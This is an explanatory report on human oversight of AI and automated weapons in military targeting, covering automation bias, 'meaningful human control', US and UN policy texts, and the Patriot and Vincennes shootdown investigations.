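# Human oversight of AI in military and state security decisions: training, limits and accountability

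## What does it mean to oversee an AI system in military and security work?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed a human mind, such as recognising objects in images, predicting events or writing text. Armed forces use it for many jobs. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, lists command, intelligence, drones, logistics and training among them. It also notes that countries define "the military" differently. In some, soldiers police streets and guard borders, so the question of who supervises the software applies to policing and border control as well as combat.

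Most people who write about the subject want humans to stay involved in the kill chain, the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) finds much less agreement on why they should be involved or what they should do. Their role is usually called human oversight, which means monitoring an automated system with the knowledge, time and authority to question, correct or stop it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that its main purpose is to reduce risk. On that view, a supervisor who could never have changed a bad outcome was not overseeing the system.

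Organisations buy AI systems because people are slow or make mistakes, and then ask the same people to catch the systems' mistakes. Sterz and colleagues also note this awkwardness in the job.

### Three kinds of tool

What a supervisor can do depends first on what the tool gives them. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action. People load target profiles in advance, and the weapon's sensors and software look for a match, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. This doesn't require AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Autonomy is often a setting on a weapon that people can also operate by hand, such as the "auto-fire" mode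 of the American Patriot air-defence system. Once the weapon is running, the supervisor can at best stop it. Users have to judge whether an attack would be lawful before they switch the weapon on, and the situation may change afterwards.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers a person assessments, targets or courses of action, which the person may accept or reject. Such systems go back to the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), when they relied on intricate decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. One system might flag a vehicle in drone footage, another might forecast where enemy troops will move, and a third might rank targets or plans of attack. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes that these tools do not "make" decisions but often influence them a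 great deal. A false output does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it, so safety depends on whether the user can tell that it is false.

General language-model assistants are programs trained on huge collections of text that answer questions and draft documents on almost any subject. Blanchard and Bruun treat them as decision-support systems when they are used for targeting, and mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot to help choose a munition. They are discussed separately here because they give the user finished prose with reasons attached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can mislead users by stating wrong information confidently and fabricating justifications for it, and that flexible tools without a defined use confuse operators. An officer can compare a ranking with last month's rankings and count the errors, but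 a general assistant's error rate is harder to define because each user asks it something different.

The boundaries between these tools are not sharp. Klaudia Klonowska, in a conference session summarised by the Asser Institute, distinguishes them by whether the software can connect its data processing to the use of force, with or without a person in between. Blanchard and Bruun add that a decision-support system in effect works as an autonomous weapon if its operators habitually approve whatever appears on the screen.

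### From sensor to strike

A hypothetical case shows where a person could step in. An army is fighting an armed group whose members wear no uniform, and the army's software suggests that one man is a member. In the legal article *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) divides this kind of targeting into stages, each of which can put a civilian on the target list.

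People first decide, before any data comes in, that active members of a particular group are lawful targets. Wolf found few signs that states intend to use AI for this decision. If the lawyers get it wrong, people who later review individual names are unlikely to notice, because every name will fit the category.

The sensor data comes next, in this case phone records, intercepted messages and drone video. An intelligence officer could ask how old the records are or whether the phone has changed hands, and could order new collection. The officer could also ask what data is missing. CSET notes that sensor placement and enemy deception both skew what a system receives.

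No sensor can detect membership of an armed group, so the people who set up the system choose signs that tend to go with it. Wolf cites media reports of signs such as changing phones every few months or sharing a chat group with a known militant. Each sign is weak alone, so the software combines many of them into a score. Somebody must then decide how high a score makes a person a proposed target. In Wolf's made-up example, 99 of every 100 people who show all the signs are fighters, but only half of the fighters show all of them. An army that requires a full match will miss half of the fighters. If it accepts people who show nine-tenths of the signs, it will find more fighters but also list more civilians. A commander can change this threshold and can demand tests of the error rate first. Setting the threshold is among the most consequential choices in the process, and it happens before any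 analyst sees a name.

The analyst now has the man's name and his score. According to Wolf, she can catch an error in two ways. She can look at some of the data the software used and ask whether the result seems right, though she has no realistic chance of redoing the calculation. Or she can consider something the software did not use, such as an informant's report that the man repairs phones for a living, which would explain why he keeps changing them. She can reject the proposal or hold it back until she knows more. If one proposal in a hundred is wrong, a list of 1,000 names contains about ten civilians. An analyst who catches half of the errors leaves about five civilians on the list, and she will probably also reject some real fighters.

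A legal adviser reads the file next and asks whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The adviser can ask for more evidence, or recommend a smaller weapon or a different time. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, Israeli procedure uses AI at the early intelligence stage, followed by corroboration and a legal review in which advisers check the facts as well as the law. The article describes the rules but does not establish how thorough each review is in practice. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, is concerned that decision-support tools will reduce the weighing of civilian harm to a calculation. The adviser also needs to know where the casualty estimate came from, because if software produced it too, the review may rest on the same mistaken data as the proposal.

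The commander has the most options. He can refuse, wait, send a patrol to look, or tighten the threshold for the next list. He is also furthest from the raw data, because by this point the phone records have been turned into a score, and the score into a recommendation with two approvals. In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper linked to NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, Scherrenburg writes that every digital system simplifies reality and asks who decides what it filters out.

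Even a correct decision to target someone can lead to the wrong strike, because the attackers still have to work out where that person is. If the army finds a man by tracking his phone, it may find his brother, who borrowed it. The crew carrying out the strike can compare faces, look for bystanders and break off the attack. Wolf cites the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war. Nobody had judged the embassy to be a lawful target, but the attackers mistook it for a different building.

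### The vocabulary of loops and trust

Writers on the subject describe human oversight in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person is in the loop when the system cannot act without their approval, like an analyst who must approve each name before it goes on a target list. A person on the loop watches the system and can stop it, like an air-defence crew that leaves its launcher in automatic mode but can override it. A person out of the loop can neither watch the system nor stop it, like a soldier who buried a mine and has since left the area.

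People use these phrases loosely. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes F/A-18 launches from aircraft carriers. The flight computer controls the launch, and pilots keep their hands off the stick because their corrections make a crash more likely. In its manual, the US Navy asks them to "remain out of the loop" while monitoring closely. By the definitions above, a pilot who watches and could still take over is on the loop. Kahn argues that direct human control is sometimes more dangerous than automated control, and that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security.

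The work of overseeing an automated process is called supervisory control. A person sets goals for the process, watches it and intervenes when needed, instead of operating it by hand. For example, an operator exercises supervisory control by giving a drone its patrol area and recalling it when a civilian convoy appears.

How well people oversee an AI system depends on how much they trust it. Automation bias, which means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst confirms a "missile launcher" although the image in front of her shows a water tanker. In an error of omission, the person misses something the system did not flag. For example, a coastguard officer might overlook a boat in plain view on his camera because no alarm sounded. An approval step does little to prevent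 errors of omission, because the reviewer sees only what the software has flagged.

Sterz and colleagues explain why good systems are harder to oversee. When a tool is nearly always right, it is rational for the person overseeing it to attend to other tasks, and months without a bad result can teach that person to stop checking.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. A logistics officer shows it when he abandons a route planner after one bad forecast and returns to his own guesses, which have a worse record. Calibrated trust, which lies between the two, means relying on a system as much as its accuracy in the situation at hand warrants. A naval operator shows it if she accepts the software's ship identifications in clear weather but checks each one herself in fog, where she knows it makes more mistakes.

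### Four conditions for real oversight

Lawyers and diplomats have a contested standard, meaningful human control, which requires a person's part in a use of force to be informed and effective. Sterz and colleagues offer a more usable test. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if she can change what happens, knows enough about the situation, controls her own actions and attention, and wants to do the job properly. In their view, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. Someone who could not have known or could not have acted is therefore an ineffective safeguard and the wrong person to blame.

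Oversight by a person at a targeting desk or a border post depends in large part on four things that an organisation can supply or withhold.

The overseer needs to know what data the system uses, how often it errs and in what circumstances, but she does not need to follow the mathematics. For example, she needs to know that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, as CSET stresses, and whether the current setting is one of those.

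A supervisor needs information independent of the AI system. Without it, she can only judge whether the system's answer looks plausible. People who read the system's answer first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it, so Sterz and colleagues discuss letting supervisors form their own view before they see the output.

The person overseeing the system needs enough time to understand a warning and act on it. A few seconds may be too short, and in extreme cases the chance to override the system passes before she can press the button. Blanchard and Bruun add that faster targeting allows more attacks to go ahead before better information arrives.

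Finally, she needs the authority to refuse without penalty. She lacks it if the stop button does not work, and paperwork can have much the same effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may accept an output because they doubt they could justify rejecting it. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who supervised an AI system without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash.

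The four conditions depend on one another. Extra time, for example, helps an analyst little if they have nothing to check beyond what is already on the screen. An exhausted or indifferent supervisor can have all four and still fail. How much of each a person needs also varies with the task. A carrier pilot during a two-second launch needs less than an officer who approves strikes.

An officer can easily be in the loop without the knowledge, time or freedom to judge a system's recommendations. A hypothetical lieutenant is in her first week in a targeting cell. Her screen shows a name, a score of 87 and two buttons, and no strike can go ahead without her approval. Nobody has told her what the score measures, and the supporting evidence is a summary by the same software. Forty more names are waiting, and she has half a minute for each. She must explain every rejection in writing to a major who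 has already complained that she rejects too many. She presses "approve", and the log records a human decision. Some published accounts of real targeting come close to this. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers who approved a system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, which they spent mainly on confirming a demographic characteristic. Wolf discusses the best-known of these accounts and cautions that its factual basis is in dispute.

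## What do laws and policies require of the human overseer?

No treaty specifies what an officer in a targeting cell must know, how long she must have to review each name, or what she must check before she approves a strike. She is still bound by the general law of war, international humanitarian law (IHL), which requires her side to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. IHL also applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. States have not agreed on specific rules for the human role.

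The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. At a Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, its members pledged to spend two more years developing rules for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). According to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), they left open whether those rules would be legally binding. For now, an overseer's duties come from the general law of war, her own country's policy and non-binding declarations. These sources use different words for what she is supposed to exercise, and the choice of words affects what an army may do.

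### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36, a small British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it called for such control over individual attacks. (The group is named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons.) It argued that most people would reject a machine that uses force with no human control. It also argued that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that she should, with no real awareness of what is going on, does not have control in any useful sense. The group included the word "meaningful" to rule out this second case.

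The word "individual" also matters because, without it, a commander who releases fifty munitions over a district to seek and attack targets for a day could call the whole day one attack and claim to have controlled it by giving the order that morning.

In a 2016 briefing for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out what control would require. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the weapon, the aim and the surroundings, and enough time to act or step in. Somebody must be accountable afterwards. Roff and Moyes did not say how predictable the technology has to be or how much time the user needs. That vagueness probably helped the phrase spread, since governments with quite different weapons programmes could all say they supported it.

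The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define meaningful human control precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They gave two necessary conditions for it, usually known as tracking and tracing.

- **Tracking:** the system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and machinery lie between a person and the effects.
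- **Tracing:** the system's actions must be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who designs it or interacts with it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what its use may cause. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

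A commander has a moral reason to spare soldiers who surrender. If a munition attacks any vehicle shaped like a tank and its software cannot recognise a surrender, it does not respond to that reason. It therefore fails the tracking condition wherever a crew might surrender, even if an officer watches every launch. Tracing fails if nobody understands both the sensor and the battlefield, because there is then no one to trace the result to. This may happen if the engineers understand only the sensor and the commander understands only the battlefield.

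On this account, nobody has to be at the controls when the weapon fires. That fits cases such as the carrier launches Kahn describes, where manual control by the pilot makes things worse. It also leaves a loophole, because an army could point to a designer who was "in a position to understand" the system while the officer approving its output understood none of it. The tracking condition partly closes this loophole, since it applies to the whole arrangement of people and machines. But the account sets no threshold, so it is more useful to someone designing a system than to an inspector who has to pass or fail one.

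### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ..."; the department chose not to use the word "control".

A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when, why and against what kind of target to send a weapon. She does not have to approve each target afterwards, or be able to call the weapon back. The United States told the other CCW members in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because no single level of human involvement suits every weapon and situation. The crew of a ship under attack by twenty missiles, for example, cannot stop to approve each interception. But the department itself decides what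 is appropriate, so the phrase alone does not rule out any weapon it wants.

The directive's more mundane provisions probably have more effect. Developers must test these weapons under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and training must cover the system's limits as well as its capabilities. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development starts and again before fielding, although the rules exempt some defensive systems and allow waivers in urgent cases.

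The 2023 version of the directive was still the standard reference in 2026. The Exeter lawyer Sari (2026) cites it in a working paper on how autonomous weapons select targets. That citation doesn't prove the directive remains in force unamended. A directive is easier to change than a law because the department can rewrite its own policy without a vote in Congress.

### What the UN expert group adopted

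In 2023 the CCW's members told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to write down what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be a treaty. It met formally for thirty days over three years and worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

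The drafts used a third wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' "control". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the November 2024 draft prohibited states from employing weapons that operated without such judgement and control. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) still contained the phrase.

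States disagree about what "context-appropriate" requires. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes a consultation at which In den Bosch asked states whether the law always requires human control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target. If it does, most uses of autonomous weapons are unlawful, because these weapons by definition select and engage targets without a person. If it does not, a commander can meet the standard by thinking carefully before switching the weapon on, and the UN wording is close to the American one.

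The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The following week, In den Bosch presented it to diplomats preparing the Review Conference and called it "a monumental result", according to an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report includes a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and describes how people exercise them. It also affirms that IHL applies and sets out measures on reducing risk across a weapon's life and on responsibility and accountability.

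The group's achievements include a shared description of the weapons. Paragraph 25 covers a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said for the record before the group adopted the paragraph that members understood it to apply to a system based on what it can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. Read literally, that would include an air-defence battery with an automatic mode, even while its crew fires it by hand.

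The text on the human role was still changing on 3 September, the day before adoption, when In den Bosch took delegates through a revised draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his reasons. He had deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. The December draft had said that states "shall refrain" from making or acquiring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken states' existing duties, so he removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations.

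In den Bosch also said he had amended a paragraph because an understanding "is difficult to ensure", and that the text would now ensure that the system "can be understood". His summary after adoption used the same wording. The new requirement is much easier to satisfy, because a manual can make a weapon understandable even if nobody in the targeting cell has read it and the officer on duty doesn't understand the weapon. The tracing condition has the same weakness, because it requires only a person who is in a position to understand.

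Delegates discussed the central paragraphs on human judgement in an informal session that evening. Austria complained afterwards that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described the final report as "significantly watered down". Both criticisms seem fair, but the chair's satisfaction also seems partly justified, because Russia joined a consensus that control and human judgement are required even though it sees no need for new restrictions.

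The group's clearest statement on training is in its 2023 report, where it told states to provide appropriate training and instructions for human operators and to limit a weapon's targets and how long and how widely it operates. In den Bosch said that part of the September draft followed the 2023 language and added detail to make it usable. The draft's treatment of automation bias is less clear. Armenia welcomed its safeguards "concerning reliability and bias", which could mean skewed data, an operator's excessive trust or both. In den Bosch's summary of the adopted elements mentions neither training nor automation bias by name. He and Armenia described general duties, and neither offered a standard an instructor could use to decide whether an operator was ready.

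### Should there be a binding treaty?

Before the Review Conference, there were two proposals for negotiating a protocol on AI weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of fifteen days of talks in each of two years, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

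The conference kept Peru's deadline but not the commitment to a protocol. The conference president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the verb "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the replacement as "develop", while other reports have "elaborate". The expert group may recommend a legal form for the result, including a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, could therefore say that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity.

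Many states support a treaty, but the count depends on the question. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from a monitoring project close to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument in general. It found 76 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, before the final changes to it. In October, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. Support looks weaker among the 26 states most active in the group's March session, of which 13 wanted a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position.

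Austria's main argument is that without common rules, each government will interpret "control" for itself. It fears "a myriad of national approaches" that would undermine the law everyone claims to follow. A second argument is that IHL leaves gaps in accountability because it places duties on states and individuals but none on machines. Some states believe this, In den Bosch told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint. The ICRC adds that these weapons, unlike bullets, are unpredictable because the person who activates one may not know what it will hit, when or where. In a working paper for the August session, the ICRC (2026) supported a draft prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It saw the prohibition as the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks in a form that soldiers could apply.

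The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules at the conference. In September, Russia said that IHL already applies in full and that nobody has given a convincing argument for extra restrictions. It also expects autonomous weapons to bring large advantages and thinks they may lessen the harm that IHL exists to prevent. Russia agrees that human control is important for complying with the law, but wants each state to choose the "specific forms and methods". The United States also holds that existing law is enough. China made a noncommittal statement in the same session, backing the continuous development of rules within the convention and asking for a mandate that everyone could accept.

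The opponents are right that existing law already applies. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market breaks the law today. But Russia's position accepts the principle of control while letting each army judge its own compliance. If one army gives its operators five minutes to decide and another gives them five seconds, both can report that a human was in control, and outsiders have no agreed standard for comparing them. A treaty could set one, but a binding protocol that required only "context-appropriate" control would still leave each army to judge its own compliance.

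A further, practical objection is that a treaty may not bind the armies that matter most. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) concludes that any deal is likely to include only what every party will accept. Some observers and former officers want states to prepare for talks outside the CCW. Such talks produced a strong treaty on anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

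### Decision-support systems fall between the rules

The provisions above all concern weapons. It is far from clear that Directive 3000.09 or the UN text applies to an officer in a targeting cell who uses a program that displays names on a screen.

The directive arguably leaves a gap because its definitions start from a weapon system. It covers software that finds or ranks targets when that software is part of such a system, for example when a missile launcher highlights possible targets for its own operator. A separate program that analyses phone records and produces a list of targets for an air force to bomb is not a weapon. On this reading, the directive doesn't require senior officials to review that program, and its rules on realistic testing and understandable controls don't apply. A new drone that can choose between two tanks may go through two rounds of high-level review, while a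 program that lists a thousand people for attack goes through none under this policy. Civil law is unlikely to close the gap, since the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

The UN text appears to make the same distinction, because an officer who approves each target is intervening. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari notes that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which tied a component to the working of a weapon. The adopted paragraph requires only that the parts operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere validate it and the nearest launcher fire, and the combination can change from one hour to the next. Sari argues that, read literally, the paragraph could make software part of an autonomous weapon, and subject to legal review, merely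 because it may feed into such a chain. He doubts that this was clearly intended. In den Bosch maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old.

Defenders of the present rules reply that the law of war binds people whatever tool they use. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and a software recommendation does not relieve them of that duty. American forces also have detailed targeting procedures, including standards for the evidence behind a target, lists of sites they must not strike and methods for estimating civilian harm. On this view, a special directive for decision-support software would duplicate duties its users already have.

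The reply is correct about the duties, but critics of the directive mostly want rules on testing and training, which would apply before any strike. The duty to verify applies to particular attacks. It does not clearly oblige an army to measure a program's error rate before buying it, or to teach analysts where the program tends to fail. How much checking is "feasible" also depends on circumstances that the army partly controls. An analyst with forty names waiting and half a minute for each can check very little. Commanders have duties of their own, and setting such a pace may itself be a failure of precaution, but somebody would have to examine the pace, probably after the strikes.

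### A promise to train people

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the document that deals most directly with training, and it also covers decision-support software. The United States launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. Under its training clause, states should ensure that personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, are trained well enough to understand what the systems can and cannot do, so that they can make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

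The phrase "or approve its use" is valuable because it covers a commander who sees only a recommendation that two people have already signed. The clause is also unusual in naming automation bias. But it sets no minimum amount of training and requires no test. A government can therefore claim to have met it by showing its officers an hour of slides, and the declaration provides no inspectors to check that claim.

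The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the same month as the declaration's launch, and South Korea hosted the second in 2024. About sixty states, including the United States but not China, endorsed the second summit's "blueprint for action". The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, testing, and training for the people who operate military AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. The lower number doesn't measure how well armies prepare their people, since a government can train operators carefully without signing anything, or sign and change nothing.

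## What went wrong when crews supervised automated air defences?

Air-defence crews have supervised highly automated weapons since the 1980s, and official investigators have examined some of their worst mistakes in detail. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. People were supervising the system in all three cases, and some of them had time to stop the shot.

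### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies each one by its flight path and other characteristics. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, thinks the mode suited Safeguard because commanders in a nuclear war would accept almost any risk of error. But Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and objects are easier to confuse.

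He calls the automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". Once a crew switches it on, they can do little to influence how the computer chooses and engages targets, except halt an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and the Army was very pleased with the results.

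### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the second jet began its descent, a Patriot battery detected it. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. They got no reply, so they fired in self-defence and killed both airmen on board.

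The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a British board of inquiry found. Engineers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the criteria were so broad that a jet coming in to land met them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

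The board thought the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on human factors, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, but the gap is large for such a well-studied event. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

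### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They kept batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and only standby had kept them from firing. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it switched on its seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed while flying back to his aircraft carrier.

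The tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The commanders' improvised safeguard made this mistake easy, because it meant that an order that sounded like preparation was in effect an order to fire.

An Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight, and that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. But US Central Command's published summary found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, as NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported. The summary did not explain how. Both accounts could be true, since soldiers can be poorly trained and also break rules. In a Washington Post article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, White's father, a former combat pilot,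 said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### Two out of eleven

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The two mistaken engagements, nearly one in five of the total, killed three airmen.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine enemy missiles caused damage or casualties. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With that many flights, a system that mistook one in 20,000 for a missile would produce about two false targets alongside the nine real ones. A crew could watch Patriot handle thousands of aircraft correctly, conclude that it rarely errs, and still be wrong to trust it when a hostile symbol appears.

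### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley, who had warned in a 1992 paper against the way the Army was using the automatic mode.

His team found that the trouble had started long before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training and operating procedures did not reflect this. After 1991 the Army also cut training, staffed its crews with less experienced people, put newcomers in key posts and moved soldiers on before they became proficient.

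Training consisted largely of what the Army's own board called "rote drills". Crews qualified by carrying out set procedures correctly, so they could pass without showing they could handle an ambiguous track. The board considered Patriot too lethal for people trained to that standard.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The British account implies that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves. If so, they were formally in the loop. But they had little basis for disagreeing with the computer. Hawley also admits that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this work, because people are bad at watching a reliable system for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds.

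A man whose warning went unheeded for eleven years has some reason to see the accidents as proof that he was right. Still, the Army's board and the Defense Science Board also criticised how crews were taught to rely on the system. The British inquiry gives stronger grounds for qualifying his account. It listed eight contributory factors, and firing doctrine and training together made up only one. It also concluded that a working transponder would have prevented the engagement. That would have been true however badly the Army had trained the crew. A better-trained crew might have doubted the symbol on their screen, but they would have had few ways to check it because they could not see the wider air picture.

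### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, made the quickest reform. After the second shootdown, it barred crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck. The restriction was still in force when he wrote in 2017.

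The Army accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight to the chain of decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. It also tried out a larger coordination centre at battalion headquarters to replace the two-person crews who conducted engagements from a van.

The first results were discouraging. In a 2006 test of the new software and the coordination centre, crews made friendly-fire errors similar to those in Iraq. Hawley reported in his 2007 review that these crews had been poorly prepared, which makes it hard to tell how much the new equipment helped. In their request to release the software, officials nevertheless gave a mostly positive account.

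Ten years later he still saw much of the same problem. The Army had not substantially lengthened training, and its personnel system still moved soldiers on before they mastered the job. In tests, crews repeated the old errors whenever events departed from the script. He wanted training that built judgement, but the Army had mostly added new material to old courses.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when its crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier. The ship carried Aegis, the US Navy's system for tracking aircraft and missiles and firing at them.

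Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in the CSET study *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, and that the crew failed to recognise this. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's data tapes do show a continuous climb inside the assigned air corridor, and a transponder code in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Aegis had never been advertised as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. The crew had to make that judgement, and the transponder code could not settle it because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III.

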